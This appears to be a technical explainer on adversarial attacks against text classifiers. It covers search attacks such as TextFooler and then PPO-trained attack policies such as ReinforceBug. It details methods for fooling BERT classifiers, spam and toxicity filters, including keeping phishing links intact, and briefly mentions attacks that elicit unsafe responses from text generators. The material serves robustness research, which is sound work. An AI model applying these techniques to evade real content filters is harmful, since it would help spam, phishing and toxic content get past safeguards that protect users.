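# Attack policies trained with PPO to produce untargeted adversarial text

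## Adversarial text and how search-based attacks find it

An adversarial text is one that has been altered so that a language model gets it wrong, although a human reader would still judge it as before. The model under attack, called the victim model, is usually a text classifier, which gives each text one label from a fixed list, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review. Researchers make adversarial texts to test how robust a classifier is, and sometimes add them to its training data to make it more robust.

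Most attacks search for a working alteration separately for each text. A smaller family trains a second model, called an attack policy, to make the alterations. The policy learns by reinforcement learning. It tries changes, receives a score (the reward) for each result, and becomes more likely to make the changes that scored well. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is one algorithm for this. Attack policies take most of their definitions, permitted edits and metrics from earlier search-based attacks.

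### What counts as an adversarial text

Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) give an example of a one-word attack in *TextAttack*, a paper on their software library for attacks on language models. They attacked a sentiment classifier built on BERT, a pre-trained language model that many of these studies attack. The classifier rated "Perfect performance by the actor" as positive with 99% confidence. When "spotless" replaced "perfect", it rated the sentence as negative with 100% confidence.

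For a formal definition, write f for the victim, x for the original text and y for its true label, and suppose that the victim gets the original right, so that f(x) = y. An altered text x′ is adversarial if:

1. f(x′) ≠ y, so the victim now gives a wrong label;
2. the true label of x′ is still y;
3. x′ passes every constraint, where a constraint is a yes-or-no test that compares x′ with x.

Published definitions of adversarial text differ mainly in their constraints. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, require only a minimum similarity between the original and adversarial texts. Chen, Xiao and Liang (2026), in *OASIS*, also cap the share of words the attack may change and the number of queries it may make. A query is one text submitted to the victim for an answer.

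The condition on the true label is the hard one to check, because an attack program cannot look that label up. In *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization*, Zang, Qi and colleagues (2019) describe an attacker who changes "she" to "he" in a sentence given to a gender classifier. The classifier's answer changes, but the attack is invalid because the right answer changes too. In practice, attacks rely on the assumption that the true label stays the same, as Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020) state openly in *Searching for a Search Method*. Constraints on meaning are meant to make this assumption plausible, but they do not guarantee it. For example, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, imagine a classifier that separates Modern from Early Modern English, where changing "why" to "wherefore" keeps the meaning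 but changes the correct label.

The same paper sorts constraints into four kinds and illustrates each with an altered version of Shakespeare's line about a summer's day. "Winter's day" breaks the constraint on meaning, and "Shall I compares thee" breaks the one on grammar. Heavy misspelling breaks the limit on edit distance, which counts changed characters. "Am I gonna compare thee" keeps the sense and the grammar but breaks the fourth constraint, non-suspicion, because a reader might guess that someone had tampered with it. Which constraints matter depends on the attacker. Someone trying to get a plagiarised essay past a checker needs good grammar, while people who share an illegal PDF may not mind that it looks altered.

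### What the attacker wants and what the attacker sees

An attack is untargeted if any wrong label counts as success, and targeted if only one particular wrong label counts. Roth, Gao and colleagues (2021) point out in *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* that the two are the same when there are only two labels. They differ when there are three or more, and the difference is largest when the victim model produces text. In the paper's example of a targeted attack on a translation system, "100°F" is changed to "102°F" in a cry for help, and the German output then contains "22°C", a mild temperature. An untargeted attack on the same system would only try to make the translation worse.

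Papers do not always distinguish targeted from untargeted attacks. Zang and colleagues count an attack as successful only when the victim model outputs a chosen label. This is equivalent to the untargeted test on their two-label sentiment data, but stricter on their three-label data.

Attackers also differ in what they can see. In the white-box setting, they have the victim's parameters and can compute gradients, which show how the output would respond to small changes in the input. With score access, they see only the victim's probability for each label, and with label-only access, only the label it chose. Scores are much more useful in practice. If a substitution lowers the probability of the true label from 0.99 to 0.80, an attacker with score access knows that it helped, but one with label-only access can't distinguish it from a useless substitution because the label hasn't changed.

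Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *LBA*, consider label-only attacks more practical because most real-world interfaces don't return confidence scores. Roth, Jauregi Unanue and colleagues (2024), in *A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers*, defend using these scores, arguing that most pre-trained models on the Hugging Face hub, a public repository, output them. Both can be right, since attacking a commercial service is different from attacking a downloadable model.

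Many label-only attacks, which have no scores to guide them, first find a text that changes the label and then bring it closer to the original. The attack in *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting* (2020) picks 30% of the word positions at random and swaps in random synonyms one by one until the label flips. It then restores original words for as long as the label stays wrong, and improves the resulting text with a genetic search. *PivotAttack* (Liang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) starts from the original text instead. It looks for a small group of words that keeps the label the same while the other words change, and then replaces the words in that group.

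### Why text is harder to perturb than images

Research on adversarial examples began with images, where an attacker can shift every pixel by an amount too small to see. In *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018) explain why this does not carry over to text. Every change to a text is visible, and replacing a single word can reverse what a document means. Words are also discrete, so an attacker cannot follow a gradient in small steps from "perfect" to "spotless".

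One workaround is to look for substitutes among nearby words in an embedding space, where each word is represented as a list of numbers and words used in similar contexts lie close together. But opposites also appear in similar contexts. Roth, Gao and colleagues give "fast" and "slow" as an example, and a swap like that in a film review could change the true label as well as the victim model's prediction. Many attacks therefore use counter-fitted embeddings, which have been further adjusted to pull synonyms together and push antonyms apart. Each word still has only one position, even if it has several senses, so some substitutes fit the wrong sense.

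Even with a clean list of synonyms, an attacker has too many altered texts to try them all. A text of W words, each with T possible substitutes, has (T + 1)^W − 1 altered versions, as Yoo and colleagues calculate. For 20 words with 50 substitutes each, that is about 1.4 × 10^34, so attacks rely on shortcuts.

### TextFooler, step by step

In the TextAttack library, Morris and colleagues build every attack from four parts. A goal function determines whether the attack has succeeded. A transformation proposes edits, constraints reject some of them, and a search method selects which edits to try and in what order. Morris and colleagues rebuilt 16 published attacks this way.

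TextFooler, which Jin and colleagues introduced, is a convenient example. It is an untargeted attack that replaces words with synonyms and needs access to the victim model's output scores.

1. **Rank the words.** Delete each word in turn and submit the shortened text. A word's importance is the resulting drop in the probability of the true label, f_y(x) − f_y(x without the word). If the deletion itself flips the label, add the rise in the probability of the new label. Sort the words from most to least important and drop stop words such as "the" and "when".
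2. **Collect synonyms for the top word.** Take up to 50 nearest neighbours in a counter-fitted embedding, all with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to the original word. (Cosine similarity measures how nearly two lists of numbers point the same way, with 1 for the same direction.)
3. **Filter them.** Keep only synonyms with the same part of speech. Put each into the sentence and discard it if the similarity of the whole sentence falls below a threshold.
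4. **Query the victim with each survivor.** If any of them flips the label, choose the one that leaves the sentence most similar to the original, and stop.
5. **Otherwise, keep the most damaging synonym and move on.** This is the one that lowers the probability of the true label furthest. Return to step 2 with the next word on the list. If the list runs out, the attack has failed.

Jin and colleagues' pseudocode differs from their prose description in a way that matters to anyone rebuilding the attack. The prose compares each candidate sentence with the original text, but the pseudocode compares it with the current, partly altered text, which would let small departures from the original add up.

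For a 20-word text that needs three replacements, with 50 synonyms tried for each, the ranking takes 20 queries, one per deletion, and the substitutions take 3 × 50 = 150. The total is 170, not counting the one query that scores the unaltered text. Filtering lowers this total by one query for each synonym it rejects. Jin and colleagues measured an average of 166 queries when attacking BERT on film reviews of about this length.

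How much the ranking contributes depends on how the comparison is set up. When Jin and colleagues held the share of changed words fixed, BERT's accuracy on attacked film reviews was 68.3% with words picked at random and 11.5% with the ranking. Yoo and colleagues let the search run until it succeeded or had tried every word. In one of their tests on film reviews, random order succeeded on 17.6% of texts and the deletion ranking on 17.0%. On longer Yelp reviews, with a different source of substitutes, the ranking succeeded on 91.9% and random order on 72.3%. The ranking probably often keeps the number of changes small and only sometimes determines whether an attack succeeds.

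Other attacks keep the same overall structure and change the search method:

- A plain greedy search tries every substitute for every word, keeps the single best substitution, and repeats, which for the example above would take 1,000 + 950 + 900 = 2,850 queries.
- A genetic search, such as that of Alzantot and colleagues, keeps a population of altered copies, mixes the words of pairs of the more successful ones into new copies, and makes a further random substitution in each.
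- A particle-swarm search, which Zang and colleagues adapted to text, also keeps many altered copies, and moves each by chance towards the best version it has reached itself and the best that any copy has reached.

Separating the search from the constraints also reveals unfair comparisons between attacks. Jin and colleagues reported a higher success rate for TextFooler than Alzantot and colleagues had for their genetic attack, but TextFooler allowed looser synonyms. When Morris and colleagues gave both attacks the same constraints, the genetic search succeeded more often.

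### How researchers score an attack

The attack success rate is the share of originally correctly classified texts for which the attack finds an accepted text that the victim misclassifies. A worked example in TextAttack's *What is an adversarial attack in NLP?* starts with 200 film reviews, of which the victim misclassifies 43 before any attack. The attack runs on the other 157 and succeeds on 128, a success rate of 128/157, or 81.5%. Some papers instead report after-attack accuracy, the share of all texts that the victim still classifies correctly after the attack. Here that is 29/200, or 14.5%. Because the two figures have different denominators, subtracting one from 100% does not give the other.

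The modification rate, or perturbation rate, is the share of words that the attack changed:

(1/n) × (number of positions i where wᵢ ≠ wᵢ′)

for a text of n words. Three replacements in 20 words give 15%. Counting position by position works for substitutions but breaks down once an attack inserts or deletes a word, since every later word then moves. An edit distance, which counts insertions and deletions as well, avoids the problem. Chen and colleagues average the rate over successful attacks only, so a weak attack that succeeds on a few easy texts can look very economical.

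The similarity score is usually the cosine similarity between two sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a separate model computes for the original and altered texts. Many attacks use the Universal Sentence Encoder as this model. Jin and colleagues found the score more stable on texts longer than 10 words, so it is a poor guide for shorter ones. The score also only approximates human judgement of whether the two texts mean the same thing.

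An attack's results mean little unless we know how much it was allowed to change the text. In *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text*, Singh, Brownlee and Elawady (2026) cut one victim model's accuracy from 76.8% to 5.8% with a new genetic search, while BAE, an older attack, cut it only to 27.6%. But the genetic search had no constraint on similarity or part of speech, and it changed almost twice as many words as BAE. When Morris and colleagues set TextFooler's thresholds to match human judgements of meaning and added a grammar check, its success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%.

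### What carries over from one text to the next

TextFooler uses its first 20 queries on a 20-word review to delete each word in turn and measure how much this affects the victim model's prediction. Once the label flips, it discards the resulting word ranking and any record of which substitutes worked. It starts the next review with a new round of deletions, so it is no more efficient on the thousandth review than on the first.

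More recent searches learn from their queries, but only within a single text. Guo and colleagues' attack counts how often changing the word at each position has flipped the label, and uses the counts to decide what to try next. Because the counts refer to positions in one text, they don't help in attacking another.

Chen and colleagues come closest to an exception. They search once, on 100 film reviews, for the best sequence of three attacks from a pool of seven existing label-only attacks, and then reuse that sequence on other datasets and victim models. Each attack in the sequence still starts from scratch on every text.

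An attack policy stores what it learns in its parameters and can reuse it on the next text. Roth and colleagues, who trained a paraphrasing model to attack classifiers, say that producing an adversarial text takes a few milliseconds after training, compared with minutes or even hours for a search. However, training requires queries of its own, and Roth and colleagues describe it as slow and often unstable.

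## How proximal policy optimisation trains an attack policy

Schulman, Wolski and colleagues introduced PPO in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) and tested it on simulated robots and Atari games. Nothing in the algorithm is specific to text, so an attack designer first has to describe the attack as the series of decisions and the reward that PPO needs.

### The attack as a series of decisions

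The standard description is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for how each action changes the state, and a reward. In an attack on a text classifier:

- The **state** s is the current text.
- An **action** a is one change to that text.
- The **reward** r is a number computed from the victim model's answer, for example the drop in the probability of the true label.
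- An **episode** is one attempt on one text. It ends when the label flips or the policy has no permitted actions left.

The policy π is a neural network with parameters θ. Given a state s, it outputs a probability π(a|s) for each action a. Training adjusts θ to raise the expected return, which is the sum of an episode's rewards:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose three edits take the victim's probability for "positive" from 0.99 to 0.90, then 0.60, then 0.30. The rewards are 0.09, 0.30 and 0.30. With γ = 1, they add up to 0.69, the total drop in probability.

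Attack policies make their changes in two main ways. Some edit an existing text word by word. In *ReinforceBug* (Sabir, Babar and Gaire, 2021), an action has three parts: which word to change, which operation to apply (such as a synonym or a particular kind of typo), and which of the resulting replacements to use. For "solid", the operation that swaps in lookalike characters produces replacements such as "so1id" and "5olid".

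Other policies generate a new version of the text from scratch. Kassem and Saad (2024), in *Finding a Needle in the Adversarial Haystack*, train a paraphrasing model to do this. The state is the original text plus the tokens (words or pieces of words) generated so far, and the action is the next token, from a vocabulary of about 32,000. The episode ends when the paraphrase is complete.

In practice, word editors and generators differ mainly in when they receive the reward. A word editor can query the victim after every edit, which shows which edits helped. A generator has nothing worth submitting until the sentence is finished, so a 20-token paraphrase involves 20 actions and one score from the victim.

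### From rewards to a gradient

Neural networks normally learn by following a gradient, but an attacker without the victim's parameters can't compute one through the victim. Policy-gradient methods get around this. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RL-ATTACK*, give the derivation for a simple case, in which the policy replaces several tokens at once and the episode is over after that single step. For an original text x, the expected reward is a sum over every possible altered text x′:

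J(θ) = Σ π(x′|x) r(x′)

Only π depends on θ, so the gradient is Σ ∇π(x′|x) r(x′). Since ∇π = π ∇log π, this equals:

∇J(θ) = Σ π(x′|x) r(x′) ∇log π(x′|x)

This gradient is the average of r(x′) ∇log π(x′|x) over texts drawn from the policy, so the attacker can estimate it by sampling some altered texts, getting a reward for each, and averaging. The victim's output affects the estimate only through r, and the attacker can compute everything else from the policy. For episodes with several steps, each action gets its own term, ∇log π(a|s) multiplied by the return from that step onwards. REINFORCE follows this estimate directly.

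The gradient estimate is correct on average, but individual samples can be far off. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) gives the example of a policy with four actions, each with probability 0.25 and a reward of 1. If the policy samples the first action, the gradient with respect to the four actions' scores is (0.75, −0.25, −0.25, −0.25). An update would make the first action more likely and the others less likely, although all four are equally good. The correct gradient is zero, which is the average over the four possible samples. This sampling error is a much larger problem for an attack policy with thousands of possible actions and a limited number of queries.

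The plain method can work despite its high variance. Chen, Zhang and colleagues used it to train about 0.6 million of their model's 109.5 million parameters. Their attack cut a BERT classifier's accuracy at judging whether one sentence follows from another to about 2%, within 20 queries per text. But the policy only proposes replacement tokens. At attack time, the system still ranks tokens by deletion and tries the replacements greedily, much like TextFooler, so the drop in accuracy isn't due to the policy alone. Their comparison with an untrained copy of the attacker is a better test of the training. The trained attacker got more unsafe responses in all six settings with text-generating victims.

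### The value network and the advantage

The usual way to reduce variance is to subtract a baseline from the return, so that an action becomes more likely only if it did better than expected. The baseline may depend on the state but not on the action. Subtracting it leaves the average gradient unchanged because, as *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out, the policy is a probability distribution. The action probabilities always sum to 1, so for any state:

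Σ π(a|s) ∇log π(a|s) = ∇ Σ π(a|s) = ∇1 = 0

In the four-action example, a baseline of 1 makes the gradient zero for every sample, and the spurious pushes disappear.

PPO normally uses a second network, the value network V, as its baseline. V(s) is a prediction of the return from state s onwards. The advantage of an action is how much better it turned out than V predicted. The simplest estimate looks one step ahead:

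δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

where s′ is the next state. Suppose V predicts a further return of 0.3 for the current text. An edit lowers the probability of the true label by only 0.1, but V predicts a further return of 0.7 for the edited text. With γ = 1, the advantage is 0.1 + 0.7 − 0.3 = +0.5. The edit did little by itself but made the next edits more promising, and the advantage gives it credit for that. A greedy search, which judges each edit by its immediate effect, would not.

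These predictions can be wrong, especially early in training, so Schulman and colleagues combine the one-step estimates from later steps too:

Â = δₜ + (γλ)δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

The hat on  marks it as an estimate. With λ = 0 it relies heavily on the value network. With λ = 1 it relies mostly on the rewards that actually followed. In the robot experiments λ was 0.95. (GRPO, a later variant of PPO, drops the value network and compares several outputs for the same input.)

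### The clipped objective

The policy gradient has another drawback, which matters a great deal when every reward requires a query. The formula assumes that the samples came from the current policy. One update changes the policy, so strictly the attacker should then discard the samples and query the victim again. Schulman and colleagues found that making several updates on the same samples often ruined the policy by changing it too much.

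PPO reuses samples but limits how much the policy can gain by moving away from the one that collected them. It maximises this objective:

L(θ) = average over samples of min( ρÂ, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)  )

- **ρ** is the ratio π(a|s) / π_old(a|s), the probability of the sampled action under the policy now, divided by its probability when the policy took it. It starts at 1. (Schulman and colleagues write it as r, which is easy to confuse with the reward.)
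- **Â** is the estimated advantage of that action, which stays fixed during the update.
- **ε** is the clip range, often 0.2.
- **clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)** is ρ itself if it lies between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, and otherwise the nearer of those two limits.
- **min** takes the smaller of the two products.

Suppose an edit had probability 0.20 when the policy sampled it, and its advantage is +0.5. After some updates its probability is 0.30, so ρ = 0.30/0.20 = 1.5. The unclipped product is 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. Clipping reduces ρ to 1.2, which gives 1.2 × 0.5 = 0.60. The minimum is 0.60, and it stays at 0.60 for any probability above 0.24, so further increases in probability do not increase the objective.

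Now suppose the advantage is −0.5 and the probability has fallen from 0.20 to 0.10, so ρ = 0.5. The unclipped product is −0.25 and the clipped one is 0.8 × −0.5 = −0.40. The minimum is −0.40, and lowering the probability below 0.16 does not increase the objective further.

The minimum matters when an update has moved a probability the wrong way, as in the second and fourth rows here:

| Advantage | New probability (was 0.20) | Unclipped | Clipped | Minimum | Effect of this sample |
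|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.5 | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.60 | none |
| +0.5 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.25 | raises the probability |
| −0.5 | 0.10 | −0.25 | −0.40 | −0.40 | none |
| −0.5 | 0.30 | −0.75 | −0.60 | −0.75 | lowers the probability |

Without the minimum, the cases in the second and fourth rows would have no effect on the policy either, and PPO could not undo the mistake. Kassem and Saad print the formula with the advantage outside the minimum. This makes no difference when the advantage is positive. When it is negative, their version keeps lowering the probability of an action that is already well below the limit and doesn't correct one that has become too likely. They used an existing PPO library, so this is probably a misprint, but anyone rebuilding the attack should use the original form.

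Clipping removes the incentive to move a probability past 0.24, but it doesn't prevent this. All actions share the same parameters, so updates for other samples can still push the probability past that value, and a single large step can overshoot.

In practice, PPO also trains the value network by reducing the squared error of its predictions. Many versions add an entropy bonus, a small reward for keeping the policy's action probabilities spread out, so that it doesn't settle on a few actions too soon.

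Schulman and colleagues compared versions of the objective on seven simulated robot tasks, with three runs on each. They scaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. Clipping averaged 0.82 with ε = 0.2, 0.76 with ε = 0.1 and 0.70 with ε = 0.3. Without clipping or another penalty, the average was −0.39, worse than random, because of a very bad result on one task. This is good evidence that some limit on policy updates is needed. However, robot control is very different from editing text, so the best ε for an attack could be different.

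### Masking invalid edits

Many of a word editor's possible actions are invalid at any given step, for example because a word has no synonyms or the policy has already changed it. Training can reduce the policy's reward for trying these actions, or use action masking to prevent it from choosing them. A policy network gives each action a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. Masking replaces the score of every invalid action with a huge negative number, such as −100,000,000, before the softmax.

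If the third of Huang and Ontañón's four actions is invalid, masking it changes the probabilities to 0.33, 0.33, 0 and 0.33. After sampling the first action with a reward of 1, the gradient is (0.67, −0.33, 0, −0.33), so the invalid action's score doesn't change. Huang and Ontañón prove that this is a correct policy gradient for the masked policy, so masking doesn't bias the learning.

In one test of masking, which prevents agents from choosing invalid actions, PPO agents were trained to harvest resources in a strategy game. On the largest map, a random choice of unit was valid only 2 times in 576. Agents with masking averaged 40 points on all four map sizes. Agents penalised for invalid actions matched that only on the smallest map and averaged at most 1 point on the others. An attack policy faces a similar problem when it chooses among hundreds of words and a dozen operations.

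The mask has to apply both when the policy samples an action and when PPO computes that action's probability for the update. When Huang and Ontañón masked only the sampling, the policy changed far more between updates, and on the largest map it took 49% of the training time to solve the task instead of 18%. Removing the mask after training reduced the average return from 40 to about 17 on the two largest maps.

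In Sabir and colleagues' attack, changing a word makes all further actions on it invalid for the rest of the episode. This prevents repeated edits from making the word unrecognisable. Masking can't enforce limits on spelling, grammar or similarity to the original, because the attack has to build the altered text before it can measure them. It therefore checks these after the action.

Text generators can use a looser kind of mask. Kassem and Saad's paraphraser chooses only from the smallest set of likely tokens whose probabilities add up to 0.95. This excludes unlikely tokens, which would rarely fit, but the permitted tokens can still form a bad sentence.

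### Keeping generated text readable with a KL penalty

A generator starts out as a language model that already writes fluently, and training on the victim's scores can destroy that fluency. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, describe a close parallel. They used PPO to train a language model to continue passages from books, with a sentiment classifier's score as the reward. Pursuing that score without any restraint, they explain, would lead to incoherent text. Their remedy was to subtract a penalty from the reward:

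R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

Here x is the input and y is the generated text. The reference model, π_ref, is a frozen copy of the language model from before reinforcement learning. The penalty is large when the trained policy gives y a much higher probability than the reference model does. Its average over generated texts is β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

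Small changes in token probabilities add up over a sentence. If the trained policy makes each of 24 tokens just 10% more likely than the reference model did, the logarithm is 24 × log 1.1 ≈ 2.29. With β = 0.2, the weight Kassem and Saad use, the penalty is about 0.46. This is a substantial deduction from a reward that can't exceed 1 before the penalty.

Clipping and the KL penalty both limit how much the policy changes. Clipping limits change relative to the version that collected the latest samples, which is replaced after every round. Small permitted changes could therefore still add up over hundreds of rounds until a paraphraser produces gibberish. The KL penalty always measures change from the original model.

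Choosing β is a compromise. Ziegler and colleagues found that letting the policy move further from the reference model earned higher rewards but produced less natural text. In some experiments, rather than fixing β, they set a target for the divergence and adjusted β by up to 2% at a time to stay near it. In an attack, a very high β will leave the paraphrases hardly different from those of the untrained model, while a very low β may produce paraphrases that fool the victim only because they are nonsense.

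### The training loop and its queries

For a word editor with score access, the whole procedure looks like this:

```
 1  start with a policy π and a value network V
 2  repeat until the training budget runs out:
 3      π_old ← a copy of π
 4      for each text x in a batch, with true label y:
 5          s ← x
 6          p ← victim's probability of y for x          [QUERY]
 7          repeat until the label flips or no valid edit is left:
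 8              mask the invalid edits
 9              sample an edit a from π_old
10              s′ ← s with edit a applied
11              if s′ passes every constraint:
12                  p′ ← victim's probability of y for s′   [QUERY]
13                  reward ← p − p′
14              otherwise:
15                  undo the edit and mark it invalid
16                  p′ ← p;  reward ← 0
17              store s, a, its probability, the mask and the reward
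18              s ← s′ (or the old s, if undone);  p ← p′
19      use V to compute the advantage of each stored action
20      go through the stored steps K times, in small batches:
21          adjust π to increase the clipped objective
22          adjust V to reduce its prediction error
23      discard the stored steps
```

Only lines 6 and 12 query the victim, and an attacker who saves the answer from line 6 needs that query only once per text. With 100 texts and five accepted edits on each, the first round takes 100 + 500 = 600 queries. If K = 10, PPO then uses each of the 500 stored steps ten times without querying the victim again. An attack that uses a text generator replaces lines 7 to 18 with a complete paraphrase, one victim query and the KL penalty. The reference model runs on the attacker's own computer, so the penalty takes computing time but no victim queries.

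The total number of queries can still be large. Ziegler and colleagues trained for two million episodes, each of which needed a score. If a victim model had supplied those scores, training would have taken two million queries. Some systems also query the victim outside the training loop. Before training starts, Sabir and colleagues' attack deletes frequent words from the training texts to find which ones affect the victim most.

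An attacker can avoid querying the victim during training by using a substitute model that is easier to query. To attack text-generating models, Chen, Zhang and colleagues trained the policy against a safety classifier and queried the victims only when attacking. This works only to the extent that the classifier and the victims share weaknesses.

### What PPO does not fix

PPO improves on actions that have already earned some reward, so it learns little when rewards are rare. In *Fixed Points in Cyber Space* (2021), an attack on a network-traffic classifier earns a reward of 1 if the classifier is wrong and 0 otherwise. A text attacker with label-only access would get a similar reward. If one random attempt in 1,000 fools the victim, about 97% of batches of 32 attempts will contain no success, and the policy will learn almost nothing from them. PPO also struggled with rare rewards in Schulman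 and colleagues' Atari tests, where its final average scores were 42 on Montezuma's Revenge and 0 on Venture. Rewards are much less rare when the attacker has access to the victim's scores.

Results also depend on the random seed, the number that sets the random choices made during training. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different seeds sometimes ended at quite different distances from the reference model. They left error bars off some of their human evaluations because they had no estimate of the differences between training runs, which they considered the largest source of variation. Training can also fail. In one of Kassem and Saad's experiments, an attack on a BERT hate-speech classifier, the generator never learned an effective policy. Neither they nor Sabir and colleagues report how much their main results vary between training runs, so small differences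 between a learned attack and a rival method could be due to chance.

The hardest problem is that PPO maximises the reward as written, which may not be what the designer wanted. Ziegler and colleagues trained models to summarise articles from human judgements, and the models learned to copy whole sentences from the articles. The researchers suspected the judges used copying as a quick sign of accuracy.

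An attack policy can also earn a high reward through an edit that changes the true label, such as "a great film" to "a dull film", which is a loophole in the reward. Only the part of the reward that measures meaning can discourage this edit, and such measures make mistakes. Kassem and Saad note that BERTScore, a common similarity measure, gives a high score to "I bought an iPad" and "I bought a Laptop". The KL penalty probably helps little, since "a dull film" is fluent. Unlike a search-based attack, a policy that earns reward from such a flaw becomes more likely to use it on every later text.

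## ReinforceBug, a PPO policy that edits words across a whole corpus

ReinforceBug, which Sabir and colleagues published in 2021, edits a whole collection of texts (a corpus) at once, whereas the training loop above edits one text at a time. If the policy chooses to replace "great", the attack tries the replacement in every review that contains "great" and that the victim still classifies correctly. The idea is that many of a classifier's weaknesses are tied to particular words, so a replacement that works in one review should often work in others.

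The attack is untargeted and needs access to the target model's output scores. Sabir and colleagues tried it on two spam filters, a toxicity detector and a sentiment classifier. Sabir later presented it in *Towards Robust Machine Learning-based Cybersecurity* (2023) as a way to test systems that inspect content to prevent data theft.

### The list of important words

TextFooler ranks the words of each text separately. ReinforceBug makes one list for the whole corpus before training starts. It takes the most frequent words in the training texts and gives each word w an importance score:

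I(w) = (1/k) × Σ |F(Eᵢ) − F(Eᵢ without w)| / F(Eᵢ)

The sum runs over the k texts that contain w, and F is the probability the victim model assigns to the true label. The score is therefore the average relative change in that probability when the attack deletes w.

Suppose "great" appears in three reviews. Deleting it lowers the probability from 0.90 to 0.60 in the first and from 0.80 to 0.72 in the second, but raises it from 0.60 to 0.75 in the third. The relative changes are 0.33, 0.10 and 0.25 in absolute value, and the score is their average, 0.23. If the changes kept their signs, as they do in TextFooler's score, the average would be only 0.06. Using the absolute value makes some sense, since a word that shifts the victim's output in either direction may be worth replacing. But ReinforceBug keeps every word with a score above zero, and deleting a word almost always changes a neural network's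 output a little, so in practice the selection probably depends mostly on frequency.

ReinforceBug does not edit certain tokens. If an attacker changes the web address in a phishing email, the link stops working and the email is useless, even if it gets past the filter. ReinforceBug finds such tokens with pattern matching and a named-entity model, which recognises names in text. In emails it protects web, email and IP addresses and the names of people and organisations. In tweets and online comments it protects web addresses, hashtags and mentions of other users, and in Yelp reviews it protects names and web addresses. It stores the protected tokens separately for each text, so "great" can be protected in a review of a restaurant called Great Wall and editable in the next review.

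The list of important words is also the policy's state. When the attack replaces a word, the new word takes its place on the list. The attack program tracks the full texts and the victim's scores, but the policy's input doesn't include them. On a given corpus, every episode starts from the same list, so the policy can learn which words to change, in what order and to what. Because it doesn't receive the texts, it cannot learn to treat "great" differently in "great food" and "a great disappointment". By contrast, the policy in Chen and colleagues' RL-ATTACK encodes each document and proposes replacements to suit it.

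### What one action does

Each action combines a word from the list with an operation and a replacement. The 14 operations fall into three groups:

| Group | Operations | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to characters (7) | swap in a lookalike character; insert, omit or repeat a character; add one at either end; change a character by one bit of its computer code; use a similarly spelt word | "nearly" → "n3early", "standard" → "stanard", "clearly" → "glearly" |
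| Changes to words (2) | replace the word with a synonym; add a related word beside it | "control" → "dominance", "like" → "such like" |
| Changes of format (5) | convert between numerals and number words (one operation each way), currency symbols and words, and full and short names of weekdays and months | "eight" → "8", "Wednesday" → "wed" |

The synonyms come from the same counter-fitted embeddings that TextFooler uses. The related words come from GloVe, an ordinary set of word embeddings that doesn't separate synonyms from opposites.

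Once the policy has chosen an action, the attack carries it out as follows:

1. Find every text that contains the word.
2. Skip the texts that already fool the victim, and those in which the word is protected.
3. Make the replacement in each remaining text. The results are the candidates.
4. Discard any candidate whose similarity to the original is 0.60 or less, or that has too many spelling or grammar errors for its length.
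5. Query the victim with each of the others.
6. Keep the replacement only in those texts where it lowered the probability of the true label.
7. Mask all further actions on that word until the episode ends.

Step 6 partly compensates for information the policy lacks. If a replacement helps the attack in "great food" but hurts it in "a great disappointment", only the first text changes. The attack program uses the victim's scores to decide which texts to change, so this step would work just as well with random actions.

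Step 7 allows one attempt per word in each episode. If the policy tries a poor synonym for "great", it can't try a better one until the next episode, even in texts where the attack rejected the first. An episode ends when enough texts fool the victim or every word on the list has been tried, so it has at most as many steps as the list has words. Sabir and colleagues trained each policy for 30 episodes. With a 500-word list, that would be at most 15,000 actions, but a single action can involve hundreds of texts and a query for each.

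### The reward

The reward for an action is an average over its candidates. A candidate that fails the checks in step 4 contributes zero but still counts in the average. The contribution of each other candidate depends on whether the victim's probability for the true label has fallen below a success threshold, ν.

If it is still above ν, the contribution is the relative drop caused by this edit:

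(p_before − p_after) / p_before

This is negative if the edit raised the probability, so the policy pays for a harmful edit even though the attack doesn't keep it. If the probability is now below ν, the attack counts the text as a success, and the contribution is:

( (p_original − p_after) / p_original + similarity ) / ( spelling + grammar + edits )

Here "spelling" and "grammar" are errors per word, and "edits" is the share of words changed since the start. Sabir and colleagues describe the errors and edits as penalties, but the formula divides by them rather than subtracting them, which has a large effect.

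Suppose an action replaces "great" in three reviews, and ν is 0.5.

- The first altered review is too unlike the original. It contributes 0, and the attack doesn't query the victim.
- In the second, the probability of the true label falls from 0.90 to 0.72. This contributes 0.18/0.90 = 0.20.
- In the third, the probability was 0.90 originally, earlier edits had brought it to 0.60, and it now falls to 0.30. The total relative drop is 0.60/0.90 = 0.67. With a similarity of 0.85, no spelling errors, a grammar error rate of 0.05 and 5% of words changed, the contribution is (0.67 + 0.85)/0.10 ≈ 15.2.

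The reward is (0 + 0.20 + 15.2)/3 ≈ 5.1, and nearly all of it comes from the third review. Once an action completes an attack on any text, partial progress on the others adds little to the reward.

The division also makes the bonus depend on the text's length. If the third review had 139 words (the average for the Yelp data), one changed word and no errors, the denominator would be 1/139 and the contribution about 211. If it had 15 words instead, the contribution would be about 23. The formula pushes the policy towards few edits and clean text, as Sabir and colleagues intended. But a few long, error-free texts can outweigh everything else in an average, and the value network has to predict rewards that vary by a factor of a hundred or more. Subtracting the penalties instead of dividing by them would have avoided this.

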